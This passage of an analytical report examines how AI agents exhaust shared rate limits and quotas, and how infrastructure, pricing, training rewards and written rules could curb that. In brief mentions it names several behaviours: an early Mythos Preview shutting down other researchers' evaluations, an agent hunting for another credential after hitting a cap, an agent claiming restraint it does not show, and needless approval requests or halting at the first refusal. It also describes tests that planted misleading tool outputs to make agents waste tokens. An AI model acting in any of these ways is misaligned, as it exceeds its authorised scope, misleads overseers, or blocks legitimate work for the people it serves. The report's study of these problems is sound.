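The recovery pool works much like a retry budget. All steps share it, nothing refills it, and the host allows at most three recovery attempts per run. The host also checks whether a failed action took effect before it allows a repeat, so a timeout doesn't lead to a duplicate order or machine.

Chen and colleagues compared agents with and without the system on 127 customer-service and similar tasks. With Qwen3.8-Flash and no attack, both versions completed 76% of the tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task. They then planted misleading content and errors in the tools' responses to make the agent waste tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen at the highest intensity of each attack.

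| Attack | Tokens per task without the system | Reduction with the system | Effect on tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very long tool outputs | 912,800 | 76.9% | Down 3 percentage points |
| Repeated misleading content | 274,700 | 22.5% | Down from 57% to 43% |
| False timeouts that invite retries | 218,300 | 5.1% | Up from 43% to 48% |

The false timeouts most resemble the retry loops in this account, and the system saved the least under them. But each task contained at most four false timeouts, so even the unprotected agent could not loop for hours. The recovery pool mattered more for completing tasks. Under false timeouts, agents completed 55% of tasks with the pool and 31% without it, averaged over all intensities.

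The system protects a task's own budget more directly than it protects other users. It can hold an agent to about 211,000 tokens when a very long tool output would have pushed it past 900,000, which leaves more for everyone. But the host doesn't account for how much other users need or when. Ten normal runs at 180,000 tokens each use 1.8 million. If they all ran within a few minutes, they could take most of an organisation's limit of 500,000 tokens a minute without any run exceeding its budget.

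The limits on tool calls have the same gap. Each run may make 400 calls, so 13 runs under one GitHub token could make 5,200 requests in an hour and exhaust the token's quota. A single tool call could also start a background script that makes thousands more requests, unless the script's traffic must pass through the gateway too.

### When the limiter itself fails

Each of these measures adds a program that can refuse requests, and such programs have bugs. On 9 April 2026, Copilot's coding agent reached a rate limit that should have applied to one installation, but according to GitHub (2026), a bug applied it to all users. An update to client software had also tripled or quadrupled the requests to an internal service, so the agent reached the limit sooner.

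About 84% of requests for new agent sessions were delayed. Waits, normally 15 to 40 seconds, reached 54 minutes, and about 22,700 workflows started late or not at all. In its report on the second of that day's two incidents, GitHub (2026) describes another bug that kept the service marked as rate-limited after the limit had reset, so the delays came back in waves. GitHub had closed the first incident after 25 minutes but later reported that the disruption lasted until that evening.

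Oleksy reports that GitHub switched off the faulty cache and moved the service to separate credentials for each installation, which is the first measure described in this section. Until then, a limit meant to contain one customer's use had affected all customers.

GitHub's *Some Copilot Cloud Agent jobs not starting* (2026) attributes another incident, on 5 August, to a protective limit that engineers had enabled more broadly than they intended. The limit delayed every new agent job for 52 minutes. The service recovered when the limit's time window ran out, and GitHub cleared the backlog about an hour later without losing a job.

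Other failures had different causes. On 27 March, GitHub accidentally applied a limiter setting meant for internal staff tests to its customers. It found that this affected 66% of active users on the Pro+ plan. On 13 April, the service that manages Copilot's limits and quotas ran short of computing capacity. GitHub (2026) reports that all Copilot users had slower responses and about 20% had failed requests to the coding agent.

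Limits on each caller protect a service only if someone also watches the total. On 27 April, scrapers sent search requests to GitHub from more than 600,000 internet addresses, in a pattern designed to stay below its public API limits. Even one request a minute from each address would add up to more than 600,000 a minute. Up to 65% of some types of search failed, according to Oleksy.

Before enforcing a new limit, administrators can catch some of these mistakes by logging the requests it would refuse. If the log includes requests from people who have barely used the service, the limit's scope is wrong.

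### What does charging by use correct?

In early April 2026, Anthropic stopped customers from running third-party agents such as OpenClaw on flat-rate subscriptions. Customers could still use Claude with these agents but had to pay by usage. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Capacity was limited, and Anthropic gave priority to customers of its own products and API.

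Some subscribers who paid $20 to $200 a month used tokens worth hundreds or even thousands of dollars more than that, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026). Third-party agents also reused less cached text than Anthropic's own tools, so they needed more computing for the same work.

Under a flat fee, an owner pays nothing extra for another hour of an agent's work until a usage limit stops it. Charging by use gives the owner a good reason to look for agents left running by mistake. At $5 an hour, one such agent costs $3,600 in a 30-day month. Other customers of the provider benefit because fewer agents run for no purpose.

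Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. In May it announced separate monthly credits for agents, but it paused the change on 15 June. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirmed then that use through third-party apps still counted towards subscription limits.

Such pricing helps colleagues who share an account much less, because the employer usually pays and neither the agent nor the developer who started it bears the cost. A fixed price per token also doesn't reflect the higher value of capacity when it is scarce.

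Prepaid credit can create a shared quota. According to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, a team with three standard and two premium seats gets $260 a month in one balance, and everyone with an API key in the linked organisation draws on it. An agent that costs $5 an hour would use up the balance in 52 hours. If the organisation has no other credit, all its API requests then stop until the next month's credit arrives.

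A hard spending limit cuts off everyone it covers once spending reaches it. If an administrator sets it on a project that contains only agents, only the agents lose access. OpenAI's *Spend limits* also describes alerts, which send a message at the chosen amount but let traffic continue, so they help only if someone reads the message in time.

Buying more credit restores access after the money runs out, but it doesn't necessarily raise the per-minute token limit. A company that pays every bill on time can still have one agent use all 500,000 tokens allowed each minute while another gets errors.

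## Can training or instructions make agents leave room for others?

A scheduler can hold an agent to its share of a limit, but it can't make the agent check a test run less often or fetch tickets a hundred at a time. Developers could encourage these habits by changing the reward in training, or by asking for them in the agent's prompt or in the principles they train it on.

### Rewarding an agent for what it leaves behind

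*Be Considerate* proposes a reward that includes other users' prospects. Each step of the task earns the agent *α*₁ × *r*₁, where *r*₁ is the ordinary task reward. The last step earns it

*r* = *α*₁ × *r*₁ + *γ* × *α*₂ × Σ *P*(*V*) × *V*(*s*′)

Here *s*′ is the state in which the agent leaves the environment, and *V*(*s*′) is the total reward another user can expect to collect from there. The agent may not know who comes next or what they want, so the formula averages over several possible *V*, each weighted by its probability *P*(*V*). The factor *γ* discounts future rewards. The coefficients *α*₁ and *α*₂, which the researchers call "caring coefficients", set how much the agent's own reward and the others' expected rewards count.

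The researchers tested the formula in a grid world modelled on Minecraft. Two agents enter one after the other, and each has to make a box, which requires wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory. An agent loses a point for every step it takes. When *α*₂ is zero, the first agent leaves with the key, so the second can't make its box. The first agent puts the key back before leaving if *α*₂ is positive, and at higher values it also carries extra wood to the factory for the second agent, which loses it 12 points. The combined reward is highest at an intermediate value of *α*₂, because with the largest sacrifices the first agent loses at least as many points as the second saves.

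For agents that work at the same time, the formula adds a share of the others' expected reward at every step:

*r* = *α*₁ × *r*₁ + Σ *α*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ

In this experiment, the second agent followed a fixed routine and both needed the same key.

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
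| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Waits until the second agent has used the key | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so it only needs to give the second agent's points a weight just above 1/90. A weight above 1 only changes which of them waits.

The first formula suits a monthly quota. The state *s*′ then includes the CI minutes left when the agent finishes, and *V*(*s*′) is what colleagues can still do with them. The second formula suits a rate limit, because the colleagues are working at the same time as the agent. In the earlier example of 900 requests, the agent can finish in 10 minutes and cause 200 refusals, or slow down to 70 requests a minute, take 12.9 minutes and cause none. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each minute and a colleague loses *v* points for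 each refusal. If *α*₁ is 1, the fast run scores −10 − 200*α*₂*v* and the slow run −12.9, so the slow run is better once *α*₂*v* exceeds 1/70. If a refusal is as bad for a colleague as six more seconds are for the agent, *v* is 0.1 and an *α*₂ of 0.15 is enough. A larger *α*₂ doesn't slow the agent any further, because its colleagues need no more than 30 requests a minute.

The agent's choice is harder if it doesn't know how much its colleagues need. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they need 30 requests a minute and a 10% chance that they need 60. With *α*₂ at 1 and the same loss per refusal, an agent that averages over both cases still makes 70 requests a minute. *Be Considerate* also describes a variant that considers only the worst case. An agent using that variant would make 40 requests a minute and take 22.5 minutes, and there is a 90% chance that the extra delay would help nobody.

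Giving one person's interests a high weight can also harm someone else. In one example, an agent gives the interests of a garden's owner ten times the weight of its own. It gives up 50 points to build a fence around the garden, which forces a third agent to take a longer route. An agent that gave one colleague's release that much weight might hold up everyone else's tests.

The researchers give no method for finding out what real users want, or for putting different people's gains on one scale. Their first formula can also give an agent a reason never to finish, because any penalty for using up a quota comes only at the last step. They prove that this incentive disappears if every step lowers the agent's reward, later rewards count in full and the agent always has a way to finish.

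### Estimating a colleague's loss by swapping places

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, use a method that needs no description of what others want. Their program constructs the situation the agent would face if it and the other party swapped places, and values it by what the agent has learned from its own rewards. The agent then chooses actions by

value = *β* × (own value) + (1 − *β*) × (value after the swap)

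where *β* is the agent's selfishness.

In one experiment, a robot and a person share nine batteries. The first battery each of them collects is worth 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on. A robot that takes all nine earns 5.4 points, while a split of five and four earns the two a total of 7.4. With *β* at 1, the robot took many of the batteries. The division was most equal at 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot took fewer than the person, who moved at random. In another experiment, less selfish robots harmed a cat less often but learned more slowly to keep themselves running.

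A shared limit can resemble the batteries, since an agent's 4,000th status check of the hour is probably worth much less than a colleague's first. But swapping places works badly when the agent and the colleague want different things. An agent that has only been rewarded for passing tests has not learned the value of deploying before a deadline, so it would probably undervalue the colleague's position. Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting the other party signal a large loss. In an office, the colleague could do this with a button that reports a blocked deployment.

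Both methods rely on information that agents under a rate limit usually lack. The program in the cat experiment had the cat's location even when the robot couldn't see it, and *Be Considerate* assumes a ready-made list of possible needs and their probabilities. In both sets of experiments, the other party didn't learn from what the agent did, but a colleague whose requests are refused might make a script retry faster.

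Neither training nor instruction appears to have been tested on language-model agents that share an API limit. In the closest experiment, the GovSim fishing game from 2024, models preserved the fish significantly better when researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone fished as much as they did.

### How could this enter current agent training?

Developers could simulate colleagues in the training environment. Each sandbox would contain a rate limiter and a few scripts that send requests at varying rates, and the agent would lose reward for every refusal it caused. Each attempt would have its own scripts, so attempts would stay isolated from one another, which keeps the rewards accurate. Developers could also subtract the refusals that would have happened without the agent, as in the test proposed earlier.

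Alternatively, the developer could deduct more from the agent's reward for each request as capacity shrinks, without simulating anyone. The table shows both ideas applied to the reward that deducts 0.01 per minute. The penalty is 0.001 per refusal. The rising deduction is zero for the first 70 requests in each minute, 0.0002 for the 71st, 0.0004 for the 72nd and so on.

| Agent's requests per minute | Colleagues' requests refused | Original reward | With a penalty per refusal | With a rising charge |
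|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 75 | 60 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Either change makes the slowest run the best, but the rising charge measures scarcity, not harm. At night it would still hold the agent to about 70 requests a minute and leave the other 30 unused. It would also start too early if the colleagues sent their 30 requests at the beginning of the minute, since the agent could then use the rest without displacing anyone. The penalty per refusal avoids both mistakes, but it depends on how realistic the simulated colleagues are.

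The size of the penalty matters too. If the colleagues need all 100 requests a minute, an agent that finishes its task displaces 900 of theirs and loses 0.90, nearly its whole reward. If the penalty were slightly higher, the agent would do better to give up. Giving up may be right for a routine clean-up but wrong for an urgent repair, so the training tasks would have to vary in urgency, with larger rewards for finishing the more urgent ones.

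Developers could also collect preference data by having people compare two runs and choose the more considerate one. The raters would need to see the colleagues' logs as well as the agent's. Otherwise they might reward an agent for writing that it will respect the limit, even if it doesn't. They might also reward unnecessary questions, which look considerate in a transcript.

For language-model agents, all three ideas are still proposals, though researchers have tested some related methods. CoRL, the training method with a fixed budget, covers only the agents' own use. The congestion prices described earlier help a program choose among models, but don't train an agent. In the battery experiment, Bussmann and colleagues also trained a robot whose reward fell when the division became less equal, but this was also in a grid world.

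### What do developers' written rules cover?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish principles for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to prefer approaches that cause little disruption "to the user, as well as non-users". Its examples of side effects include spending money, delegating work to a subagent and generating tokens, which takes the user's time and money, but not using up a limit that other people share. OpenAI also prohibits models from starting subagents unless their instructions explicitly authorise it, and from accumulating computing power or credentials as a goal in itself. Neither rule prevents an agent from starting twenty subagents to finish sooner if its instructions authorise them.

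OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, and care includes attending to the people affected and following professional norms. An agent that knows colleagues share its limit could infer that it should leave some capacity for them. Press summaries of the new version mention no rule about shared limits.

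The revision also changed who can override the rule on side effects, which had been a root-level rule that only OpenAI can change. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that users can explicitly override principles at this level. He regrets the change, but adds that, according to Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, it makes no functional difference given what users could already do.

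When a limit is shared, this gives the decision to someone with a conflict of interest, because the user who tells an agent to hurry saves time while colleagues' requests are refused. A company can prevent this by putting a cap in the developer's instructions, which rank above the user's. The new version also tells models not to get around restrictions by delegating, so an agent capped at six subagents shouldn't have those six start more.

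Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes itself as playing a crucial role in training. Under it, Claude should act as a conscientious professional would, which includes staying within its authorised scope and not harming third parties on behalf of the people it works for. Claude would have to infer from these general duties that it should leave a colleague their share of a rate limit.

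Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always follow the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec.

### Do instructions change how much an agent uses?

A team can give its agents more specific rules in a prompt or in a repository file such as AGENTS.md, which coding agents read before they start work. The team might explain there that six developers share one GitHub token, and tell agents to check test runs no more than once a minute. Eight subagents would then make 480 requests an hour instead of 5,760. This helps even an agent that already tries to be considerate, because response headers don't show who else depends on the limit.

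The 2025 Model Spec says a coding agent should follow such files when a user asks it to work on the code. But their authority comes from the user, so the user can override them. A rule that has to hold even when a hurried user wants to override it belongs in the developer's instructions or in a rate limiter.

Some evidence suggests that instructions affect resource use. After its early research agents started too many subagents, Anthropic added rules to the prompt, such as using one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding. Anthropic says these rules help prevent wasted effort, but gives no figures. In Xu and Wu's experiment, the wording of a rate-limit error changed how many further calls the models made. No published experiment appears to measure whether instructions in a repository file reduce refused requests for other users.

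Instructions can also fail. The early version of Mythos Preview that shut down other researchers' evaluations had received specific warnings to be careful.

Long instruction files also add to the load. If eight subagents make 50 model calls each, a file of 1,000 tokens adds 400,000 input tokens, though caching can keep most of these from counting towards a limit. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit AGENTS.md files and prompts to avoid bloated context. It is probably worth adding two sentences about who shares the limit and how often to poll, but not a page on the ethics of shared resources.

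### When restraint does harm

Holding back helps no one when colleagues are away, and unused minutes in a monthly quota expire when it resets. If an agent puts off useful tests all month and the team ends with 1,000 CI minutes unused, the team has gone without those tests and nobody has benefited. The groups of agents that underused a service after its capacity grew made the same kind of mistake.

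Agents can also ask for approval too often. If the agent that searches Jira for complaints asked before fetching each of its 60 pages, it would interrupt someone 60 times over a search that uses about 9% of an hourly quota. OpenAI warns in the 2025 Model Spec that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could lead users to approve everything automatically. The person might then also approve the one request that locks out the team. A single request with an estimate, such as "this will use about 6,000 of the 11,000 points left until 3 pm", would be more useful.

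Slowing down to leave room for others can cost the most during an emergency. Suppose a broken payment system loses $1,000 a minute and an agent needs 900 requests to repair it. Slowing down to 70 requests a minute costs about $2,860 and prevents 200 refusals. That is worthwhile only if the average refusal costs colleagues more than about $14, and most refused status checks cost far less. An agent that stopped working at the first 429 response would do even more damage.

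### Does consideration belong in the model or in the infrastructure?

The evidence is stronger for limits built into infrastructure. A separate allowance for the agent protects colleagues regardless of the agent's model or its user's instructions, and it works on forgotten scripts as well as language models. Administrators can also check a cap by reading a number, but they would need many test runs to learn how a model behaves under pressure.

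But a limiter can only refuse or delay requests. It can't replace eight identical searches with one, and it usually has no record that a colleague has to release a new version at four o'clock. Some limits are also hard to divide in advance. Let's Encrypt allows five identical certificates in seven days, no matter who requests them, and a team would find it hard to reserve two of the five for people unless every request passed through its own software. An agent can avoid using up the five by testing its installation script on Let's Encrypt's separate test service.

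A team that can guarantee its members a minimum share should therefore do that first, rather than rely on the agent's judgement. Training and instructions are more useful for reducing the number of requests a task needs, and for limits that the team can't divide. They also matter for how the agent behaves after a request is refused, since an agent with poor judgement that reaches a cap has a reason to look for another credential.

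### Who can authorise heavy use?

OpenAI's rules require an agent to stay within an agreed scope. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the October 2026 version in which the model has $4,000 and 24 hours to book a business trip and may not exceed either limit, even if doing so would benefit the user. The 2025 version suggests recording such a scope in fields like `latest_time` and `max_cost`.

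A cost limit doesn't protect a prepaid quota. An agent with a `max_cost` of zero could still use all 3,000 CI minutes in GitHub's Team plan, because the team has already paid for them. The record would need a separate entry for the shared resource, such as a maximum of 600 minutes.

Under the 2025 rules, the original user or developer approves any extension of the scope. This works for a developer's personal GitHub limit, since only the developer's own tools lose access. It works less well for a team's CI minutes. Anyone who can change the code can start a run, but the team hasn't necessarily agreed to let one person's agent use the month's allowance. Someone responsible for everyone under the limit, normally the administrator or the team lead, should decide.

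Waiting for that person could do harm when a payment system is down at night, so the team could let the engineer in charge of an emergency approve heavy use for a fixed time. The engineer might allow the agent 90 of the 100 requests a minute for half an hour and message the ten colleagues. The colleagues would still have requests refused, but they would know why and when to try again.
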